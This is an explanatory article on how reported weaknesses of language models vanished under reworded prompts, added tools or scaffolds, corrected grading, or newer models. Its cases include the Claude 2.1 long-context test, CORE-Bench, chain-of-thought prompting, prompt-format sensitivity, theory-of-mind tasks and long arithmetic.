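# AI weaknesses that disappeared under better prompts, tools or scaffolds

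## What does it mean for an AI weakness to disappear?

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text of their own. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Researchers test what these models can do and have often reported failures, for instance at long multiplication or at playing chess by the rules. Some of those failures later went away. In a number of cases, this happened because someone reworded the question, let the model run code, or found a mistake in the test, while the model itself stayed the same.

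An AI system's apparent failures are hard to judge from outside because its abilities are uneven. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call these abilities "jagged" because a system can excel on a difficult benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and fail at something basic. A report that a strong model cannot do an easy task is therefore believable, but it may still be wrong.

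### One added line

In a small case from 2023, a failure went away when only the prompt, the text given to the model, changed. Anthropic had just released Claude 2.1, a model that could take in 200,000 tokens (short pieces of words) at once, or about 500 pages. Gregory Kamradt, a tester outside the company, hid one unrelated sentence in a long document made up of Paul Graham's essays about startups. The sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. When he asked for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco, Claude 2.1 often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer.

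Anthropic reran the test and published the results that December in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*. The model scored 27% with the original prompt. When Anthropic started the model's answer with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the same model scored 98% on the same test.

Anthropic said it had trained Claude 2.1 to avoid claims that a document does not support, and that this training made the model unwilling to answer from a sentence that looked out of place. To check this, the company put a line declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" into the middle of a US spending bill. The model noticed the reference but would not treat the holiday as real. Anthropic also asked about a sentence that did belong to Graham's essays, and reported that the model answered correctly wherever the sentence appeared, with no change to the prompt.

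Anthropic's scores are better supported than its explanation that the model was unwilling, rather than unable, to answer. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a reason to prefer that explanation. It also wrote that the added line improved results to between 90 and 95% on the sentence that belonged in its document, which fits poorly with the claim that the model had already been getting that question right.

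Claude 2.1 is long out of date, and its successors no longer have difficulty finding a planted sentence. The database company Chroma reports in *Context Rot* that models from 2025 score nearly perfectly on this kind of test. But in Chroma's own experiments, models including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 became less reliable as the input grew longer. The line added in 2023 removed a failure on one test but left open how well models use long documents in general.

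### What goes into a test

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in, repeating this until the answer is complete. Because the input at each step includes the answer so far, a few words at the start of a reply can steer the rest. The model computes the probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, whatever the prompt.

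A model's output usually depends partly on chance, so the same prompt can lead to different answers, and careful testers run several trials. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* shows how much the scoring rule can then affect the result. A system that passes a task in 75% of trials will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time. A tester who counts one success in three tries as a pass will report a far higher pass rate for the same system.

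A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. These steps help because each one becomes input for the next, which gives the model more computation to spend on the problem and somewhere to keep partial results. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended this line by line. A system with one compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean. At first users had to ask for such steps in the prompt. Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought without being asked. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.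 The chains of thought of reasoning models can still wander or repeat themselves.

A tool is an outside program that the model can call, such as a calculator, a search engine or a Python interpreter. The model can only produce text, so it calls a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. Other software recognises the request, runs the program and puts the result into the prompt, where the model reads it like any other text. A bare model answers without tools.

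A scaffold, or harness, is a program that developers write to call a model repeatedly and manage its memory, tools and retries. With a scaffold, a model can work as an agent. It can install software, read any error message and try again, for hundreds of steps if necessary. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

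All this requires text, and most tests set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read or write during a task. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that compares AI agents, the *CORE-Bench Hard* page lists reasoning budgets of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, depending on the setting, for reasoning models from developers other than OpenAI. If the budget is too small for the problem, the grader receives a wrong or missing answer, and the score does not show that the budget was the cause.

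*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts published gains from such aids into a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with an amount of computation C does as well with an aid as an unaided model trained with a larger amount C′, the aid's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, at roughly ten times the running cost. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The researchers ran no experiments of their own and did not place high confidence in any single estimate, and the models concerned are now old.

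### A score belongs to a model, a set-up and a task

Every test of a model has a set-up, which is everything around the model: the prompt, the answer format, the token budget, the tools, the scaffold and the scoring. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that even in the simplest use, one should think of a language model as a system of two parts, the model and an "elicitation protocol" such as the prompt. Elicitation is the search for a set-up in which a model does as well as it can on a task.

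Model M in set-up U gets a score s(M, U, T) on task T. A published failure shows that s was low for the U that was tested. The claim that M cannot do T is much broader, since it covers every U, including those nobody has tried, and a success in any one of them refutes it. The 27% was a good measurement of Claude 2.1 with a certain prompt, but poor evidence that the model could not find a sentence in 500 pages.

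Anwar and colleagues likewise write that prompting and further training often reveal abilities nobody had seen in a model, but cannot rigorously establish that an ability is absent. They add that a benchmark score does not show whether a model is incapable of a task or has misread or not adopted the tester's intention, and that safety training can suppress an ability without removing it. If Anthropic's explanation is right, Claude 2.1 was a mild example of such suppression.

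If U ranges over every set-up, it includes prompts that contain the answer, and with those almost any model would pass almost any test. A useful claim of inability therefore has to name the set-ups it covers, such as the bare model, or the model with a Python interpreter and 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Testers can then check the claim, and a success under more generous conditions does not contradict it. Whether a generous set-up reveals an ability or supplies it is a separate dispute. Reported failures seldom come with such limits, especially once they become headlines.

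### Four kinds of reversal

A reversal is a later result in which a reported failure no longer occurs. There are four kinds, depending on what changed between the failure and the success.

| Kind of reversal | What changed | What it means for "this model cannot do it" |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected test | The task or its scoring | The evidence for the claim was unsound |
| Better prompt | The wording of the input | The claim was false, or too broad |
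| Added tool or scaffold | The software around the model | The claim may still hold for the bare model |
| Newer model | The weights | The claim may have been true of the old model |

Real cases often mix these changes. At the end of 2025, a CORE-Bench score went through two of them in about a week, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Sayash Kapoor, 2025) reports them separately. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The agent has to set up the paper's software, run it, and answer questions about the output. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark team's standard scaffold. It scored 33% with the team's more general scaffold, according to the leaderboard's page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the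 model in Claude Code, the company's own scaffold for programming, and it scored 78%.

The rest of the gain came from correcting the grading. The team that built the benchmark had run every task three times and accepted answers within a statistical interval around its own results. When all three runs gave the same result, the interval had no width, so even a rounding difference counted as an error. Anthropic cites an answer of 96.12 that was marked wrong because the key had 96.124991. Some other tasks had more than one valid reading. The team checked the answers by hand, accepted eight that the automatic grader had rejected, and dropped one task whose dataset was no longer online. These changes brought the score to 95%.

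Kapoor gives no figure for the old scaffold under the new grading, so the split of 36 points for the scaffold and 17 for the corrected test depends on the order in which the changes came. He also observes that many grading errors had not shown up while agents scored around 20%, because weaker agents rarely got far enough to be marked down unfairly.

Faulty tests are common enough that when a leading model scores zero on a task over many trials, Anthropic assumes the task is usually broken. Fixing a test can also lower scores. For example, TauBench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, once counted empty responses as successes.

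Neither a better prompt nor an added scaffold changes the model's weights, so improvement from either is evidence about what the original model could do. But while a prompt adds only words, a tool may do part of the task, as when a calculator does the multiplication. Success with a tool is therefore the combined result of the model and the tool, and evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

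A newer model has different weights, so the failure and the success come from two different models. The old report may still have been right about the old model. The new result refutes a broader claim, such as that models of this type would never manage the task. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair reported faults in Python projects, rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year. This rise doesn't show that the models at 40% could have reached 80% with better prompts. Further training also changes the weights, so a model that has been trained further counts as a newer model even when the product keeps its name. A user who repeats an old experiment in a chat product may be testing a different model with different tools, and cannot tell which of them made the difference.

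A rise from one model to the next is not proof of an old limit either. New models tend to arrive with new scaffolds, and a published test can find its way into the training data of later models, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call data contamination. The way to separate model from set-up is to run the old model in the new set-up and the new model in the old one. For CORE-Bench those figures exist, before the correction of the grading:

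| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42% | 78% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so a gap of nine points is weak evidence, but the gap of 36 points is stronger evidence. In CORE-Agent, the newer model appeared no better than the older one, or slightly worse, but in Claude Code it was far ahead. Kapoor was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. Claude Code greatly improved the newer model's results but did not improve those of the older model, Opus 4.1, as one would expect if many of Opus 4.1's failures were real limits of the model, although a third scaffold might have done better.

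## How much can the wording of a prompt change the result?

Rewording a prompt takes no programming, unlike building a scaffold. Some prompts improve results by letting the model work through the problem before it answers. Changing only the punctuation or phrasing can also change scores, sometimes by more than the difference between two models.

### Why an immediate answer can hide an ability

A language model computes each token by passing its input through the same number of layers, however hard the question is, and each layer works on the output of the one before. If the prompt requires an immediate answer, the model has to fit all its reasoning into a single pass, including steps that depend on the results of earlier steps.

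Suppose three people each hold a ball and then swap in pairs several times. Who ends up with the red ball depends on the last swap, and the effect of that swap depends on the one before. If the model can write down who holds what after each swap, each token it writes starts a new pass through its layers, which can use the results of earlier passes. A model with L layers that writes n tokens of working before its answer can therefore apply up to (n + 1) × L layers in sequence, instead of L.

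On this account, writing out the steps should help most when many of them depend on earlier ones. Wei and colleagues reached much the same view in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which named the method. They put worked examples with written-out reasoning into the prompt. Their intuition was that this helps most when the task needs several steps, the model is large, and scores on the task have hardly risen with model size.

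### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added one sentence after the question, "Let's think step by step". The model then wrote out its reasoning. A second prompt repeated the question, the added sentence and the reasoning, and ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A program took the first number, or the first option letter, as the answer. For comparison, the same model also answered directly, without writing out any reasoning.

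The main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. These are some of its scores on the twelve datasets:

| Task | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (word problems with several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Working out a date from a description | 49.3% | 67.5% |
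| AddSub (easier word problems) | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The results fit the serial computation account fairly well, since the sentence helped on multi-step problems but not on easier arithmetic or questions of everyday knowledge. Examples without reasoning helped much less. Eight solved problems in the prompt raised the MultiArith score to only 33.8%, while eight with the reasoning written out raised it to 93.0%.

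Not all of the gains came from reasoning, however. One task asked whether a coin was still heads up after four people had each turned it over or left it alone. The direct score was 12.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When Kojima and colleagues replaced the phrase used to prompt the answer with a plain "The answer is", the direct score rose to 53.8%. The lower score probably reflects replies that the program could not read as yes or no. With the plain phrase, written steps raised the score from 53.8% to 87.8%, a large gain but less than half the original one, from 12.8% to 91.4%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, the same change of phrase raised the direct score from 12.7% to 54.3%, and written steps then added nothing.

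A broader test came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) reports that the best models had passed the average human rater on 65% of them. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) gathered tasks on which no reported model had done so. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) says they also dropped tasks that lacked human scores, had too few examples or were awkward to grade. They called the remaining 23 tasks BIG-Bench Hard. The models that had fallen short on these tasks had all been made to answer directly. When Suzgun and colleagues added worked examples with written reasoning, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, passed the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks, and Google's PaLM did so on 10.

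*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* reports, as its title indicates, that examples with invalid reasoning improved results as much as examples with valid reasoning. If so, the examples probably worked mainly by getting the model to write out its own steps, rather than by teaching it how to solve the tasks.

Not all passes on BIG-Bench Hard show reasoning either. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduced a harder replacement, points out that some problems had shortcuts. In a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever there were three line commands. Most of the problems also needed only a few steps, because their designers had designed them to test the models of the time.

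### Changes that leave the meaning alone

Asking for steps changes what the model has to do, but much smaller edits can also move a score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of the prompt. For example, a prompt might label its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:", and the variants changed the capitalization, the punctuation after each label, or the spacing between the parts. The instructions, the solved examples and their order stayed the same. The researchers defined the spread as the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

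The study tested ten formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using GPT-3.5 and models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. The median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and on one task LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 points. These figures are lower bounds because the study tried only ten formats per task. The effect persisted with larger models and with more examples. Unreadable answers, which had distorted the coin task, cannot explain the main results, because these were scored by which valid answer the model gave the highest probability, without using a written reply.

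No prompt format worked well for every model, so giving models the same prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other model led by at least two points in a second format about 14% of the time. In roughly three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher who had tried only one format could have published either ranking with confidence.

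Rewording has similar effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment with 20 models, 39 tasks and over 6.5 million test instances, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking. It also cites a case in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored about 9% with the worst prompt and about 55% with the best. A tester who had used only the worst prompt could reasonably have reported a failure.

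These swings can be large on single questions and still cancel out over a whole test. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and a smaller version of it 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each one 100 times per prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". On individual questions, GPT-4o's success rate differed by as much as 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other. Over all 198 questions, results from the polite and commanding prompts did not differ significantly.

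Meincke and colleagues found that both models did worse without an instruction on how to lay out the answer. Without the instruction, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all 100 attempts fell by about 9 points, but the share it answered correctly in most attempts barely changed. The instruction made the model more consistent, but there is little sign that it helped with questions the model usually got wrong. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that formatting matters consistently.

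### Nested grammar and the instructions that people get

Comparisons between models and people can also be unfair, because human subjects in an experiment normally receive instructions and often some practice. In one dispute about grammar, the models had received neither.

The dispute concerned sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." The verb "holds" has to agree with "man", although "near the cabinet" separates them, and this clause sits inside another that runs from "keys" to "are". In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz and colleagues tested GPT-2 models of several sizes on such sentences by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the correct and incorrect forms of the verb. Accuracy was almost perfect without the words "near the cabinet" but fell below chance with them,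 so the models preferred the wrong form more often than not. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), people also made more errors on the longer sentences, but did not drop below chance as the network did.

Andrew Lampinen replied in 2024 that the human subjects had been told what to do, while the models had received only the sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes his experiment. Lampinen put two example sentences before each test sentence, which gave the models less practice and less information than the human subjects had. He tested two sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. With these examples, the smaller one, with 7 billion weights, did at least as well as people and surpassed them on the more complex sentences. The larger one, with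 70 billion, beat people on almost every sentence structure. Eight examples improved both models further.

This removes the basis for saying that such models in general cannot handle nested grammar. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2 itself, because Chinchilla is a different and much larger model, so the failure and the success differ in the weights as well as in the prompt. This objection does not apply to the improvement from two examples to eight, which occurred within the same models.

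### Theory of mind and altered stories

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and know. Psychologists often test it with stories about false beliefs. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and the child being tested has to say where John will look for it. In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved such stories about as well as nine-year-olds.

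Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details in Kosinski's stories that should change the answer. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as the completion of a sentence about what Sam believes is in it. The probability was 98% when the story said instead that Sam could not read. In the cat story, Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is. Mark had moved it out of the basket himself, but the model gave "basket" a 99% probability.

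Even these results were somewhat sensitive to formatting. Ullman first reported that the transparent bag also changed the answer to a second question, about which food Sam was pleased to find. He withdrew this claim after tracing the change to an extra space before one sentence. The model favoured popcorn with one space and chocolate with two.

Two months later, Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, argued that critics had tested models without examples of reasoning and had often scored only a single word. Moghaddam and Honey ran 16 short stories 20 times each. Asked directly, GPT-4 answered about 79% correctly. With two worked examples and an instruction to think step by step, it answered all of them correctly. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose by 41 points to 91%. Many of its earlier failures were replies that the story did not give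 enough information. People scored 87%, but they had 18 seconds to read each story and then answered without seeing it, while the models had access to the text throughout. The scoring was also lenient, since a reply could count as correct if it offered the right reasoning as one of several possibilities.

Moghaddam and Honey showed that direct questions had understated what these models could do on ordinary stories. They did not answer Ullman, because both their worked examples follow the pattern his alterations were meant to break. In one, Anne leaves lasagna in a dish, and Ian eats it while she is away and refills the dish with spaghetti. In the other, ice cream melts while the girls who put it in the freezer are asleep. A model could copy from these the rule that someone who misses a change keeps the old belief, pass many ordinary stories, and still go wrong when the container is made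 of glass, where the person can see inside.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261, he wrote, we should suspect that it has memorised answers, rather than credit it with 99% success at multiplication. This argument is persuasive when the claim is that a model has a general method, but it doesn't show which part of the method is missing. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) edited the story of the transparent container a little at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), spelling out such implications removes many of the errors. This suggests that much of the failure concerned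 everyday knowledge about seeing rather than beliefs as such. However, a model given the missing inference no longer has to make it, so passing with such a prompt is weaker evidence of its ability than passing without one.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's alterations, in case newer models had seen the originals in training. They tested four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude. On five of the alterations the models did well, and Claude made no errors. On the other two, in which the returning character can see where the object now is, nearly every answer was wrong. In one of these stories someone moves a flower while Adu is at school. Claude's reasoning identified "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look in the old place. The researchers suggest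 that the task requires a mental picture of the room, but the words in Claude's reasoning also fit a simpler explanation, namely that the model matched the story to a familiar type.

### The side demands of a task

In both disputes, a failure could come from something other than a lack of the ability being tested, such as a misunderstood question. Developmental psychologists call these extra challenges task demands and have long warned that they can hide what a young child knows. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands lower the performance of weaker models more, as they do with younger children.

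Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models, with between 1 and 70 billion weights, on the same knowledge in an easier and a harder way. For grammar, the easier test compared the probabilities that a model gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The harder test put both sentences into a prompt and asked which was more correct. For reasoning, the easier test compared the probabilities of fixed answers, and the harder one required the model to produce the answer. The gap between the easier and harder tests was larger for smaller models in three of the four areas. In the fourth, puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, the effect was not statistically significant, and the Pythia family of models mostly did not show the pattern. When Hu and Frank followed a single model through its training, the easier test also revealed knowledge earlier than the harder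 one.

For the reasoning tasks, some of this may be an artefact. A model that knows nothing will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never produce it unaided, so the weakest models would probably show a gap anyway. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing is right 50% of the time either way. The effect appeared there too, but only just above the usual threshold for significance. A small model's failure on a complicated test is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than the same failure by a large one.

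### Prompts for reasoning models

Reasoning models now learn in training much of what the 2022 prompts elicited. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a chain of thought now helps smaller models than it used to. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) observes that on mathematics problems, looser guidance has begun to do better than prompts that impose their own steps. Recent models produce worked solutions without being asked, and the paper suggests that imposed steps may now interfere.

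The reasoning steps themselves still matter. In the experiment by de Haan and colleagues, Claude was the only model whose thinking the researchers could switch off. On the five alterations that the models mostly handled, it earned full marks with thinking on and 70% of the marks with thinking off, though the size of the difference is uncertain because each alteration had only two stories. Reasoning steps don't help on every task. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of theory of mind in which step-by-step prompts without examples failed to improve the results of ten models, including GPT-4, and sometimes made them worse.

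Models are still sensitive to format, though some of this sensitivity comes from grading, as in the 2022 coin task. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks, varying the instructions about the form of the answer, and collected 140,000 replies. Sensitivity differed sharply between the models, and much of the variation in accuracy depended on whether a program could read the reply. A developer can fix that part without improving the model.

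*Brittlebench* (2026) suggests that even the strongest models are still sensitive to wording. Edits that kept the meaning lowered average performance by up to about 21% across the models it tested. Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when the questions contained typing errors. That drop is far smaller than the worst cases of 2023, but those were the most extreme results from many formats and tasks, so comparing the two does not show how much models have improved. The edits still changed scores enough to reorder models on leaderboards, where a lead of a point or two may depend on the prompt.

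## Can language models do long arithmetic?

Multiplying two long numbers on paper means applying a few simple rules many times. To multiply 47 by 86, a person first multiplies 7 and 4 by 6, carrying where necessary, and gets 282. The same steps with the 8 give 376, which stands for 3,760 because the 8 is in the tens place. Adding 282 and 3,760 gives 4,042. This takes four single-digit multiplications. Two n-digit numbers take n² of them, so doubling the length of both numbers quadruples the work.

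Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products. Most of these also require adding a carry, and each resulting digit must then be added in a column. That makes roughly 3n² small operations, or about 30 for three-digit numbers and 800 for sixteen-digit ones. If a solver gets each operation right with probability q, independently of the others, and never notices a mistake, it gets all k operations right with probability q^k. At 99% accuracy per operation, it would get all 30 right about 74% of the time, and all 800 about 0.03% of the time. To get all 800 right even half the time, it would need more than 99.9% accuracy on each.

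A solver can therefore know the whole method and still fail nearly every long problem.

### The failure reported in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known report of language models failing at long arithmetic. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew to five digits. Adding solved examples to the prompt barely helped.

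To test whether the models only lacked practice, the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it far beyond the point where its scores levelled off cost $50,000 and made no difference. Another possible cause was that models split long numbers into tokens of several digits. The researchers trained a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, from scratch on 90 million problems with one token for each digit, and it still failed to multiply two three-digit numbers.

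Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, match fragments of problems from their training instead of learning a general procedure. Some fragments are still useful. For example, the models learned to predict the last digit of a product, which depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

They also gave a theoretical argument. Suppose a task needs n independent steps, each wrong with probability ε, and wrong steps still lead to the right answer with probability at most c. The chance of failure is then greater than (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ). As n grows, this bound approaches 1 − c, which is close to 1 when c is small.

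The formula holds for any solver that has a fixed error rate and does not correct itself, including a careful accountant without a calculator, so it can't show a defect specific to transformers. It stops applying if the solver checks its work or a system takes a vote on each step.

Compounding errors do not fully explain the 2023 scores. If GPT-4's 59% on three-digit products came from 27 equally error-prone operations, each operation succeeded about 98% of the time. At that rate, five-digit products, which take 75 operations, would come out right nearly a quarter of the time, but accuracy was close to zero. More likely, a model answering directly has too few layers to carry out the whole procedure before it starts to write.

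### Room to write the steps

Maxwell Nye and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in 2021, when they taught models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. A scratchpad is a kind of chain of thought that usually follows a fixed layout designed by the researcher. In the multiplication scratchpad that Dziri and colleagues used, the model wrote out the product of each pair of digits, the digit to keep and the digit to carry.

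Writing out the steps in a scratchpad didn't enable GPT-3 to do long multiplication reliably. After training on worked problems of up to three digits by two, it was nearly perfect at those sizes but failed entirely on larger ones. Putting scratchpads in the prompt improved scores, but the benefit shrank to nothing as the numbers grew. The model also didn't always get its answers from the written steps. On problems of four digits by two, a size missing from the training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had memorised many products.

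Reasoning models do much better at long arithmetic. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use calculators (*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*). On multiplication, the models that wrote little or no reasoning did very poorly, with none scoring above 60% on a measure of roughly what share of an answer's digits are right before the first mistake. Scores improved only when models could write long chains of thought.

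The models' chains of reasoning ran to between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single difficult calculation. Some models may also have had help, because outside researchers cannot see whether a company's system runs a calculator in the background. Kreitner and colleagues found no sign of this in the reasoning they could read, and the models still made mistakes, but the researchers treat the scores as upper bounds on what the models can do alone.

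Longer numbers still cause errors, even in addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) gave models 100 random addition problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that worked without code, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most of these models made some errors at 20 digits. Several other prompts did not significantly improve the results. Wrong carries and misaligned digits together made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Accuracy did not fall in this way for Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum.

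A model's mistakes can also hint at how it calculates. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that larger models more often miss a product by an exact multiple of ten. For 34 × 29, such a model might answer 1,006 instead of 986. People make the same kind of mistake in long multiplication, and the paper treats it as indirect evidence that larger models use a similar method. But an answer that is off by 20 still has the correct last digit, which the shortcut in *Faith and Fate* would also produce. Carries provide better evidence, because larger models struggle more with problems that involve carrying, and recalling a memorised answer doesn't require any.

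Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, examined answers to 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got one of the last digits wrong, the wrong digit usually still had the correct parity (odd or even), so these models seem to compute a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. Errors further to the left were more often off by one, as after a missed carry.

### The same method in base 7

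A model that has learned a general procedure should be able to use it with unfamiliar numbers. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight openly available reasoning models, which had 1.5 to 120 billion weights. The problems used numbers of one to ten digits, and some were in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6 and a column carries when it reaches 7. The prompt explained the carrying rule. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem.

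The models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, they failed to solve an average of 40% of the problems in 32 attempts. The steps are the same as in base 10, but a model that has memorized 6 × 5 = 30 has to write the product as 42 in base 7. Most models were presumably trained on far fewer examples of base-7 arithmetic.

The token budget may explain part of the failure. Liu and colleagues stopped every attempt at 10,240 tokens. Base-7 multiplication took 7,391 tokens on average, and under some conditions the average equaled the limit, so every attempt there must have run out of tokens. Other models had used up to three times as many tokens for one calculation in base 10. The unsolved problems are therefore weak evidence that these models cannot multiply in base 7.

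Allowing only one attempt per problem would have made the results look even worse. The smallest model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first try, but 98% within 32 tries. A user who didn't already know the answers would still have to work out which attempt to trust.

### Leaving the calculation to an interpreter

In 2023, Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced "program-aided language models", and Wenhu Chen and colleagues introduced "program of thoughts". In both methods, the model writes a program and an interpreter does the arithmetic. To multiply 4,827 by 3,961, the model writes one line of Python, and the interpreter returns 19,119,747. The model still has to copy the numbers correctly and choose the right operation, but the number of steps where it can make a mistake no longer grows with the square of the number of digits.

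Kreitner and colleagues call both tools and long reasoning chains crutches. With a tool, the model has to recognise each calculation, write it correctly and wait for the result, which takes time and adds new chances for error. They instead give each number a single token that encodes its binary form, and even small language models trained this way learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly. These were newly trained models, so the result is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do in 2023. But it suggests that some of the trouble came from how models represent numbers, as Dziri and colleagues had suspected before their own test with single digits failed.

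Python already has multiplication built in. A better test would use a problem that has no ready-made command, so that the model has to work out the method itself and write it as a program.

### Finding the next term of a polynomial

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) designed a task of this kind in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. It uses a Boolean polynomial, a formula whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Each term multiplies several input bits together, so it equals 1 only if all of them are 1. The terms are added under the rule that 1 + 1 = 0, so the output is 1 when an odd number of terms equal 1.

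Every term contains one switch bit and three of twelve data bits. The model receives the first g terms and 32 examples, each giving the input bits and the output. In every example, the next term's switch is on and any later terms' switches are off. The model has to name the three data bits in the next term. There are 220 possible combinations, so a random guess is right about 0.45% of the time.

A solver can find the answer in two stages:

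1. For each example, work out the known terms whose switches are on, and cancel their total from the output. What remains is the value of the next term. If the known terms add up to 1 and the output is 0, for instance, the next term must be 1.
2. Collect the examples in which the next term is 1. All three of its data bits must be 1 in every one of them, which rules out most of the other bits. Examples in which the term is 0 can rule out further combinations.

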